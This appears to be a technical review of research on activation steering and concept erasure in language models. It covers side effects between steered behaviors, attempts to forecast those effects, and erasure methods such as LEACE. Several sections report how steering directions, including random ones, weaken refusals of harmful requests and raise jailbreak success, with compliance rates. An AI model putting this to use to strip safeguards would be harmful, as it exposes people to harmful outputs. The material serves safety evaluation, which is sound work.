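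The effect can reverse because the two entries in the matrix come from different interventions. A thorough reply covers more, which may include what the model doesn't know, but a model pushed to disclose its uncertainty may say only that it can't be sure.

The formula for the main pattern allows for this, because each behavior has one number for its effect as an intervention (a) and another for its response to interventions (b). Suppose thoroughness has a = 1 and b = 1, while uncertainty disclosure has a = −0.5 and b = 0.4. Then:

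- Steering toward thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.
- Steering toward uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

These numbers are invented, and the real pair may depend on other patterns too. But the example shows why a single measure of how "related" two behaviors are can't predict both effects.

Cho and colleagues found reversals with prompts as well. When they asked a model to be expert, its replies seemed more efficient than neutral replies 66 percent of the time, but when they asked it to be efficient, its replies seemed more expert than neutral ones in less than 40 percent of cases. Cho and colleagues suggest that expertise usually includes efficiency, whereas forced efficiency removes the depth that expertise needs. Asking for impartiality made replies seem less empathetic, but asking for empathy made them seem more impartial.

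A developer who tests how steering behavior A affects behavior B therefore can't assume that steering B will have the same effect on A. To measure a full matrix of these effects, they have to test both directions for each pair of behaviors, which is about twice the work of testing one.

### The same target with a different method or model

Ong and colleagues used one steering method throughout. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods on three models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The methods differ in how they find a direction and in what they do with it:

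| Method | How it finds the direction | How it applies the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Ablates it throughout the network |
| ACE | Difference of means | Resets the component along it to a typical value instead of zero |
| CAA | Difference of means from two-choice questions | Adds it at one layer, only at tokens after the user's instruction |
| PCA | Direction along which the activations vary most | Adds it at one layer |
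| LAT | Direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most | Adds it at several layers |

The benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas, which Siu and colleagues call perspectives. One is refusal. Two are forms of bias (stereotyped answers to questions and agreement with toxic statements), and two are forms of hallucination (answers that conflict with a supplied document and false claims made without one). The other four are reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as sycophancy. The researchers steered the models to stop refusing, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on the other areas.

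They define effectiveness as the gain on the target divided by the largest gain possible. A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale that ends at 1 closes a fifth of the gap, so its effectiveness is 0.2. Entanglement is their measure of cross-effects:

entanglement = √(mean of the squared changes on all non-target datasets)

Changes of −12, +2, +1 and 0 percentage points give an entanglement of 6.1, compared with an average absolute change of 3.75. Entanglement is higher because squaring gives large changes more weight. It lies between the average absolute change and the largest one, and it treats gains and losses alike.

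The target made a clear difference. Averaged over methods and models, the entanglement in percentage points was:

| Steering goal | Social behaviors | Moral judgment | Honesty | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Hallucinate less | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Show less bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning hardly changed under any of the three goals, but social behaviors changed a great deal when the models stopped refusing. In the worst case, one social behavior deteriorated by 76 percent.

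Siu and colleagues also separated harmful changes from beneficial ones, leaving out political views. Of 990 changes on non-target datasets, 515 (52 percent) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, so they made up 84.3 percent of the squared entanglement. Honesty was an exception when the models stopped refusing, since its gains outweighed its losses.

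Methods that achieved the same goal still had different cross-effects. PCA and CAA both reduced the false claims Llama made when given no document, but PCA also made the model more faithful to supplied documents, while CAA made it less faithful.

The side effects also depended on the model. Steering Gemma and Llama to stay faithful to supplied documents reduced hallucinations in both, but it shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all the hallucination experiments, political shifts ranged from 28 percent left to 25 percent right. Steering Llama toward better moral judgment improved its score on everyday moral dilemmas by up to 21.2 percent, but two of the methods also increased both kinds of bias.

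The political results need some caution. The test asks a model to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion, and under the standard settings Llama failed to give a valid choice about two-thirds of the time. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The answers were capital letters, so part of the shift may reflect the letter bias described in the previous section rather than politics.

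The methods are also hard to compare because their results depend on how strongly each is allowed to steer the model. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best on the target. They rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Under this rule, DIM got Llama to comply with about 80 percent of the harmful requests in the validation set, compared with 7 percent for PCA and 1 percent for LAT. Without the rule, PCA reached 52 percent and LAT 58 percent. Dropping the rule often more than doubled entanglement across the benchmark, so a method may appear to have few side effects partly because the rule kept it weak.

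The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement can be high even when a method has little benefit, provided it disturbs other behaviors even less. LAT had the best ratio for reducing bias in Qwen, at 8.37, but every successful attempt to reduce bias closed less than a fifth of the remaining gap.

### Refusals that hold only for plain requests

Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods to reduce overrefusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they built the steering directions from examples that included proper refusals of harmful requests, to make steering less likely to weaken those refusals.

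They then tested each model on harmless lookalikes of dangerous questions, on general knowledge, on plainly harmful requests and on the same harmful requests placed in jailbreaks. The safety score is the share of replies that a separate model did not classify as harmful. The results for the difference-of-means method, before and after steering, were:

| Model | Answers harmless lookalikes | MMLU score | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
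|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering worked as intended, and most of the four models stayed nearly as safe on plain requests as before. But all four became less safe on jailbreaks. The other four methods also made every model less safe on jailbreaks, and the drops ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points across all 20 combinations of method and model.

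Steering mostly left general ability intact. The only method that significantly reduced it was a vector trained directly on examples of good replies, which cut Qwen's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33. Safety on plain requests fell in more cases, by 10 points in the larger Llama model with one method and by 7 or 8 points in the smaller Llama model with each of three methods.

To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé projected Qwen's activations at one layer onto two dimensions. The jailbreak versions of harmful requests lay close to harmless requests. A direction that makes the model more likely to answer requests that look harmless would then also make it more likely to answer the jailbreak versions. The projection covers only one layer of one model, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

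The methods that reduced overrefusal the most also tended to weaken safety against jailbreaks the most. The two goals may really conflict, or some methods may have steered the model more strongly, which would increase both changes.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they steered models to follow a supplied document over their own memory. The steered models still answered correctly without a document, but irrelevant documents misled them more often.

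Ong and colleagues' matrix would not show this kind of damage. They used borderline prompts to test how a model handles sensitive requests in ordinary wording, and did not test jailbreaks. A zero in the refusal column therefore doesn't rule out a loss of safety on inputs like those Goyal and Daumé used.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. To test whether fine-tuning changes the effects of steering, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes before and after fine-tuning in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025). Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

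An overall bias score can hide this difference. Suppose a model completes sentences with a stereotype 50 percent of the time, with its opposite 35 percent and with something unrelated 15 percent. Among the relevant completions, 59 percent are stereotyped. If steering changes the shares to 50, 48 and 2 percent, that figure falls to 51 percent. The model then looks almost unbiased, although it produces stereotypes as often as before.

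Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviors overlap more. This is still a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the earlier experiment in which fine-tuning linked two behaviors. If they are right, cross-effects measured in a pretrained model may understate those in the chatbot built from it.

### How far the results can be compared

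The four studies with detailed figures differ in almost every choice that affects the size of a cross-effect:

| Study | Models | Scoring | Strength of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 4 to 12 billion parameters | One LLM judge | Widest range in which text stayed coherent |
| Siu and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | Fixed answers and LLM judges | Best result on the target, within a limit on other changes |
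| Goyal and Daumé | 2 to 8 billion | Fixed answers, refusal phrases and a harm classifier | Best balance between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones |
| Cho and colleagues | Two with 8 billion, and GPT-5-mini | One LLM judge | A single instruction in the prompt |

Even within one study, steering strengths are hard to compare. Ong and colleagues measured strength relative to the typical length of an activation. They steered the smaller Gemma model at no more than 0.8 to 6 percent of that length, depending on the behavior, but steered Qwen at up to 30 to 80 percent. Qwen's higher share of significant cross-effects could therefore reflect stronger steering rather than a greater tendency for its behaviors to affect one another, so the researchers compare effect sizes only within a model.

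The model judges introduce their own errors. Cho and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare replies, some of which it had written itself. Siu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score social behaviors, a task on which earlier work found only moderate to good agreement between GPT-4o and people (average kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues treat these results as trends, not precise measurements, which matters because social behaviors showed the largest cross-effects in their study. They also cut replies off after 64 tokens, so a caveat or refusal that came later would not count.

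The largest steered model had only 12 billion parameters, also far fewer than the strongest current models. Cho and colleagues could test GPT-5-mini only with prompts. They found weak cross-effects in task-oriented conversations, but that doesn't establish how a larger model would respond to steering.

Some findings recur despite these differences. Siu et al. and Goyal and Daumé both found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests usually changed little, while safety or social behavior changed much more. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that steering has done no damage. Ong et al. and Cho et al. both found reversals between pairs of behaviors, and both found that making replies shorter or longer changes many other qualities.

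The details are less consistent across models. The split between terse and elaborate replies appeared in all three of Ong and colleagues' models, but the behaviors with the most cross-effects differed between models. In Siu and colleagues' experiments, removing refusal severely worsened moral judgment in Llama and barely affected it in Qwen. But within the Qwen family, removing refusal changed social behaviors more than any other area at all three sizes they tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

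## Can collateral effects be predicted before the intervention?

Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model to measure their cross-effect matrix. A developer who could calculate side effects from the steering directions alone would avoid nearly all of that work. A common rule of thumb is that two behaviors interfere in proportion to the cosine similarity of their directions, which would make this calculation possible.

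### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Suppose behavior A has the direction (1, 0) and behavior B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.6. Steering toward A with strength 2 adds (2, 0) to the activation, which raises its component along B's direction by 1.2. If B's direction were (0, 1), the same steering would leave that component unchanged.

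The rule assumes that the model expresses B in proportion to the activation's component along B's steering direction. This may not hold, because a direction that works for steering B isn't necessarily the one that later layers use to determine how much of B to express.

Some overlap between directions is probably unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They can't all be at right angles to one another, so changing one affects the others. Real models have thousands of dimensions but may represent even more concepts.

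The cosine between the directions for two behaviors can also change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* found that the directions for the same two tones of voice could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The rule matters most for safety, where a developer might consider a new steering direction harmless because it has a low cosine with the refusal direction. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why some check is necessary. The researchers steered three models to answer harmless requests more readily or to write in JSON, and both kinds of steering weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests.

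The best evidence for the cosine check comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward and away from nine behaviors, including sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both plainly and in two simple jailbreaks. Steering usually changed the rate of harmful replies modestly on plain requests and much more on jailbreaks. Some directions made the models less safe and others safer. A behavior's effect on safety was hard to predict from its name. For example, steering toward coordination with other AI systems generally made the models safer.

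The cosine was a much better predictor. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict a direction's effect on jailbreak success from its cosine with the refusal direction. With one of the jailbreaks, the line explained 85 to 91 percent of the variance in five of the six models. It explained only 2 percent in the smallest model, but the lines for plain requests and the other jailbreak explained 66 and 88 percent there. Each line was fitted to only nine points, and Li and colleagues did not test it on directions left out of the fit.

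Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the effect, by ablating the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding the vector to the activations. If the overlap were the whole cause, ablation should have removed nearly all of the change in safety. It reduced the average change by 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models and by 11 percent in the smallest. The cosine can therefore rank directions well even though most of the change comes from the rest of the vector. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which they ablated only one, and that later layers may restore the component they removed.

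### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found damage where there should be almost no overlap. They steered models in 1,000 random directions and tested each direction on 100 harmful requests. They did the same with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the first version of the paper, random directions made the models comply in 2 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The abstract of the conference version lowers the range to 1 to 13 percent. The first version also found autoencoder features somewhat more harmful than random directions, while the later abstract calls the two comparable.

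In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with any given direction. Korznikov and colleagues steered at up to twice the average activation length, which would push activations along the refusal direction by only about 3 percent of that average. Overlap with a single refusal direction is therefore unlikely to explain most of the damage.

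The pattern across prompts is also hard to explain with a single direction. In a simple account described by Xiong and colleagues, the model calculates a harmfulness score w·h from the activation h and refuses when the score exceeds a cutoff. Steering along a vector v with strength α changes every prompt's score by the same amount, αw·v. Suppose one request scores 1 point above the cutoff and another scores 3 points above it. Lowering the scores by 2 makes the model answer only the first request, and lowering them by 4 makes it answer both. In this account, no direction can make the model answer only the second.

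Korznikov and colleagues did not find this ordering. A feature that weakened refusal of one request was often barely more likely than average to weaken refusal of another. Features that worked on the hardest categories were only slightly more likely to work on easier ones, and no feature worked on more than half the requests. The strength of the steering may explain part of this inconsistency, because garbled replies counted as safe and a direction may garble some replies but not others.

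The two studies are more compatible than they look, because Li and colleagues predict a direction's average effect over 100 requests, whereas Korznikov and colleagues ask what a direction will do to a particular request. The average can be predictable even when the effect on each request is not. Also, random directions all have cosines near zero with the refusal direction, so testing them can't show whether larger cosines matter. The results suggest that a strongly negative cosine with the refusal direction is a warning sign, but that a cosine near zero does not guarantee safety.

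Ong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues'. Across about 50 steering directions per model, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. When they adjusted for the range of steering strengths, the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. No 95 percent confidence interval extended above 0.19, which rules out the moderate positive correlation that a safety check would need.

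However, the two studies measured different outcomes. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly a model handled borderline requests in ordinary wording, whereas Li and colleagues' clearest results came from jailbreaks. The refusal directions probably differed too. Li and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless requests, while Ong and colleagues' general method contrasts prompts that express a behavior with prompts that suppress it. A developer can't assume that a cosine check validated in one of these settings will work in the other.

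### Why a symmetric measure must fail

Any measure of similarity between two attributes is symmetric, so it predicts the same sign for the effect of changing A on B as for the effect of changing B on A. When the two effects have opposite signs, as they did for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure, one of the predictions must be wrong.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation that helps explain the mismatch. Duan applies it to features inside the model, but it works for behaviors too. If the push is small, then

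change in behavior j ≈ α(gⱼ·vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the steering direction for behavior i and gⱼ is the gradient of behavior j, the direction in which the activation has to move to increase j fastest. The reverse effect depends on gᵢ·vⱼ, which involves two different vectors.

Take the directions from the first example, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the gradients are g_A = (1, −1) and g_B = (0.5, 1). Per unit of strength:

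| Steered behavior | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The steering vectors for A and B each change their intended attribute, but steering A raises B, while steering B lowers A. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6 regardless of which one is used for steering, so it can't predict this difference. Whitening the vectors (rescaling them so that dimensions in which activations vary widely count for less) doesn't help, because the whitened cosine is symmetric too.

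A symmetric measure predicts the same effect for steering behavior i on j as for steering j on i, so it makes errors whenever the two effects differ. Among Ong and colleagues' pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. A symmetric measure gets exactly one sign right in each of these pairs, so it can predict at most 87 to 91 percent of the signs. For effect sizes, the best symmetric prediction is the average of the two effects, which misses each by half their difference. The squares of these errors add up to 35 to 41 percent of the sum of the squared effects for steerable behaviors, although some of that is measurement noise.

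### How much similarity explained

Cosine similarity fell well short of these limits. Ong and colleagues held out one behavior at a time, fitted a line relating cross-effects to cosines for the other pairs, and used it to predict the missing row and column. Across all behaviors, the plain cosine explained 6 percent of the variance in the smaller Gemma model, 1 percent in the larger one and 19 percent in Qwen.

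The best variants explained 22, 23 and 19 percent. The whitened cosine did best in the Gemma models and the plain one in Qwen, so choosing the best one requires the measured cross-effects that the cosine was supposed to predict. Small changes in the calculation also had large and inconsistent effects. Removing the component that all the steering directions share raised the percentage that the plain cosine explained from 1 to 23 in the larger Gemma model and lowered it from 19 to 3 in Qwen.

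In a separate, smaller experiment that did not steer every behavior at the same layer, cosine similarity explained none of the cross-effects. Significant cross-effects appeared at every level of similarity, including between behaviors whose directions were nearly perpendicular. The more recent paper *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also measures cosine similarity and the effect of steering separately, and treats the relation between them as an open question.

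### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' alternative represents the steered behavior by its steering direction and the measured behavior by a separate vector, so the forecast doesn't have to be symmetric. It has four steps:

1. The model writes between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary replies without steering. The researchers record the activations at the layer where they would steer and at another layer four or five layers later. An LLM judge scores every reply on all 67 behaviors.
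2. For each behavior j, they fit a linear probe rⱼ, a vector whose dot product with the later activation predicts the judge's score.
3. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. This approximates what the layers in between do to an activation.
4. To forecast the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j, they calculate ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩, the dot product of Wvᵢ and rⱼ.

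The product Wvᵢ estimates the push as it will be when it reaches the later layer. Its dot product with rⱼ estimates how much the push will raise the score for behavior j, or lower it if the value is negative.

Suppose vᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), W maps (x, y) to (x + 0.5y, y), and rⱼ = (−1, 1). Then Wvᵢ = (1.0, 0.8), and the forecast is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. The dot product of vᵢ and rⱼ without W is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, which has the wrong sign if W describes the intervening layers correctly.

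The probes and W have far more coefficients than there are replies, so the researchers used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, to avoid fitting noise. They fitted both without steering the model. The forecast also covers effects on behaviors that nobody has managed to steer, because the measured behavior needs only a probe.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviors they had set aside, either as new behaviors to steer or as new behaviors to measure. They used only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered text. Accuracy here is a rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the forecast puts them in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random. The ranges cover the three models:

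| Method | New steered behavior | New measured behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| Probe without W | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Forecast with W | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behavior's measured effects | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.89 |

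The forecast beat the plain cosine in all six comparisons, significantly in five, but was still far from the limit. Its accuracy fell to between 0.16 and 0.30 when the researchers included all 67 measured behaviors.

Copying side effects did better, but it requires an existing cross-effect matrix. For a new steering direction, the researchers found the already measured direction with the highest cosine similarity and copied its row of side effects. Cosine similarity is more useful here because similar directions are similar interventions, so it is reasonable to expect similar side effects. That doesn't mean steering one of the two behaviors will change the other.

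The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of an effect. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecaster got the sign right 68, 78 and 71 percent of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time. But the plain cosine got 66, 75 and 67 percent right on the tenth it predicted to be largest, and Ong and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two methods' accuracy in a matched comparison. The forecaster has clearer advantages in ranking effects and in covering behaviors without a steering direction.

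The forecaster found only 18 to 23 percent of the effects in the largest tenth. It predicted the correct sign for 90 to 97 percent of those it found. To catch 62 to 69 percent of the largest effects, a developer would have to test the top half of the predictions.

A much simpler method was better than the forecaster at finding large effects. It averages how much each behavior changed when the researchers steered other behaviors, and predicts that the same behaviors will change most again. If a developer has time to check five behaviors, this method would pick two or three with large effects on average, while the forecaster would pick one or two. Some behaviors change easily. The measured behavior explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in effect size, while the steered behavior explained only 5 to 15 percent. Unlike the forecaster, however, the simple method needs a measured matrix.

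Most of the forecaster's error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and applied the probes to the actual change in activations, accuracy hardly improved in two of the three models. A probe fitted to recognize expertise in ordinary text may fail on steered text, which can differ from anything in its fitting data. Fitting the probes to measured steering effects instead raised the correlation for new steered behaviors to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than the original probes extract, but using it requires steering experiments.

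### Rules that change with the model

Duan also tried to predict side effects before steering, using 300 autoencoder features in each of four models. The predictors included how much other features' directions crowd the feature's own, how often it is active alongside other features, and how directly it changes next-token scores. Duan measured collateral effects as changes in other features inside the model on Wikipedia passages, so the results don't directly show how a chatbot's behavior would change.

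These predictors did better than a feature's frequency or strength alone, but the most useful one varied by model. In GPT-2-small it was crowding, and for collateral effects in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, it was the direct effect on token scores. Choosing features that the method predicted to be clean reduced collateral effects in GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, but there was no confirmed reduction in Pythia. A developer can reuse the procedure on a new model but must refit the rule.

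Another paper on autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026), found that crowding was moderately correlated with how easily a feature could steer refusal. It leaves open whether crowding also predicts side effects.

### Exposure mappings based on geometry

A tempting shortcut for choosing an exposure mapping is to keep only the steered behaviors whose directions have a cosine similarity above, for example, 0.3 with the direction of the behavior in question. An experimenter could then define every exposure without any steering runs.

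The shortcut makes two assumptions that the evidence contradicts. It assumes exposure is mutual, so if steering thoroughness counts as an exposure for uncertainty disclosure, steering uncertainty disclosure must also count as an exposure for thoroughness, with the same predicted effect. It also assumes that steering a behavior with a low cosine has no effect.

The shortcut can also group opposite effects together. If the directions for concision and refusal both had a cosine of 0.4 with the direction for uncertainty disclosure, the mapping would give both interventions the same exposure, even though in the earlier invented matrix one lowers uncertainty disclosure and the other raises it.

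A mapping based on the forecasts ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩ avoids the symmetry, since steering i can count as an exposure for j even if steering j doesn't count as one for i. It could also separate predicted rises from predicted falls. But the forecasts miss most of the largest effects unless the cutoff is loose. They also can't predict interactions, because the forecast for steering several behaviors at once is the sum of the separate forecasts. The experimenter would still have to test such a mapping on the steered model.

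### What a forecast can replace

Forecasting saves little work for a developer who has already chosen one steering direction. In Ong and colleagues' design, measuring all the cross-effects of one direction takes 1,920 replies. Fitting the forecaster takes about as many, and its predictions are much less accurate than the measurements.

This approach saves work when there are many candidate directions, because the same probes and matrix W can be used for all of them. The length of Wvᵢ alone gives a rough ranking of directions by their total side effects, with rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. Part of that ranking reflects differences in steering strength. After Ong and colleagues adjusted for this, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant. A developer could use the ranking to discard the worst candidates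 and measure the rest.

Developers can also use the predicted signs to design the measurement. If steering for concision is predicted to reduce uncertainty disclosure, they can include more prompts on which the model should express uncertainty. But a forecast near zero doesn't justify leaving a behavior out of the test. The forecaster also doesn't predict actual changes in score, so unlike an equivalence test, it can't show that a change stays within an acceptable margin.

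Ong and colleagues also tested the forecasts only on the kinds of prompts they had used to fit the probes, which did not include jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the steered model itself before release, including with automated attacks, and to repeat the tests whenever the steering vector, layer or strength changes.

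## What is lost when a concept is erased?

Forecasts of steering's side effects are rough, but an experimenter can exactly calculate part of what concept erasure removes. Erasure targets information rather than behavior. For example, a company that uses a language model to sort job applications by profession may want to remove gender from the model's representation of each application so that no later step can use it. This could also make profession harder to read from the representation, because gender and profession are correlated in most real data.

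### Early methods

Adversarial erasure trains a model alongside a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the concept from the model's activations. The model is rewarded when the adversary fails. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that this often fails to remove the concept completely. A new adversary trained afterward may still be able to predict the concept, even if the first one could not.

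*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which erases a concept from a model's activations without changing the model's weights. An experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict a concept, such as gender, from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, then removes the direction given by the classifier's weights. The experimenter repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing. *Amnesic Probing* (2021) used the method to test whether a model relies on a concept. If the model predicts words much worse after the erasure, it was presumably using the concept.

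*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that erasing one concept can also erase others correlated with it. A classifier trained to predict gender also uses information about profession if most of the nurses in the data are women. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for gender and one for profession, and the classifier's weights are (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction leaves only 0.6 × gender − 0.8 × profession, a single number that mixes the two. If that number still predicts gender even slightly, a second round of removal erases it too, and the activation no longer contains any information about gender or profession.

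### When no linear classifier can find the concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated rounds with a single calculation. They call a concept linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it from the representation better than a constant guess. They prove that a concept is guarded in this sense exactly when every number in the representation has zero covariance with it. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

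For a concept z that is either 0 or 1, with a share p of examples at 1, the covariance with the i-th number is

Cov(xᵢ, z) = p × (mean of xᵢ where z = 1 − overall mean of xᵢ)

Zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for that group's average representation, so both groups get the same average score. Under the usual convex losses, variation around that score cannot reduce the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. If the average representations differ, a linear classifier that puts a small weight on the difference will beat a constant guess.

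Many projections achieve zero covariance, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that moves the activations least. Assume that the average activation is zero, and write Σₓₓ for the covariance matrix of the activation's numbers and Σₓ_z for their covariance with the concept. LEACE chooses the matrix P that solves

minimize the mean of ‖Px − x‖² subject to PΣₓ_z = 0

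The solution is

P = I − W⁻¹ΠW, with W = Σₓₓ^(−1/2)

LEACE first whitens the activations with a matrix W, so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. Π then picks out the part of the whitened activation that lies along WΣₓ_z, the whitened covariance with the concept. LEACE undoes the whitening on that part and subtracts it from the original activation. If the average activation is not zero, LEACE subtracts the average before this calculation and adds it back afterward. If some directions never vary, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse in place of the inverses.

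For a concept with two values, Σₓ_z points along the difference of means, the same vector that researchers use for steering. If the activations are white, LEACE ablates that direction. Otherwise, LEACE and ablation differ. Suppose that an activation has two components, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that only x₁ covaries with gender. Ablation turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), a mean squared change of 1. LEACE turns it into (0.5x₂, x₂), a mean squared change of 0.75, because it replaces x₁ with the best linear guess from x₂, which is uncorrelated with gender.

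The guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the covariances. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) calculated the erasure on one set of examples, trained classifiers on a second and tested them on a third. LEACE left almost no linear trace of gender or profession in BERT, a text model. In HuBERT, a speech model, classifiers could still recover some information about the erased concept from new data.

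It is also unclear what an activation without gender represents. LEACE moves both groups' averages to the overall average, so if 70 percent of the biographies are about men, the shared point lies closer to the men's old average. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender, which have no "absent" value. It applies LEACE only to a disease-detection task, where a symptom can be absent.

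### Protecting a task while erasing a concept

LEACE takes no account of what the activations are for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second constraint. Their method, SPLICE, also makes as small a change as possible, but it has to keep the covariance with a chosen task label y:

PΣₓ_z = 0 and PΣₓ_y = Σₓ_y

In a two-dimensional example, the activations have identity covariance (Σₓₓ = I), their covariance with the concept lies along (1, 0), and their covariance with the task is (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves a task covariance of (0, 0.8).

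SPLICE also has to send (1, 0) to zero, so the first column of its matrix is (0, 0). The second column, multiplied by 0.8, has to equal (0.6, 0.8), so it is (0.75, 1):

P = [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]]

SPLICE changes the activation (x₁, x₂) to (0.75x₂, x₂) and keeps the task covariance at (0.6, 0.8). But the mean squared change rises from 1 to 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625, because SPLICE removes x₁ and adds the unrelated term 0.75x₂ in its place.

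The mean squared change grows quickly as the concept and the task become harder to separate. In this two-number case, it is 1/(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two covariances. A cosine of 0.6 gives the 1.5625 above, and 0.9 gives 5.3. At a cosine of 1 there is no solution, since SPLICE can't both remove and keep the same direction.

### The same information in a different form

In the example, SPLICE preserves no more task information than LEACE, although it appears to. The LEACE output (0, x₂) and the SPLICE output (0.75x₂, x₂) both contain only x₂.

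Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two erasers have the same kernel (the set of vectors that a projection sends to zero), a linear classifier retrained on either output makes exactly the same predictions. This holds when training has a single best solution and no regularization (a penalty on large weights). An invertible linear map turns each output into the other, so the new classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. LEACE, SPLICE and an older method that skips the whitening, spectral attribute removal (SAL), all remove the same directions, so under these conditions the choice among them doesn't change the retrained classifier's predictions.

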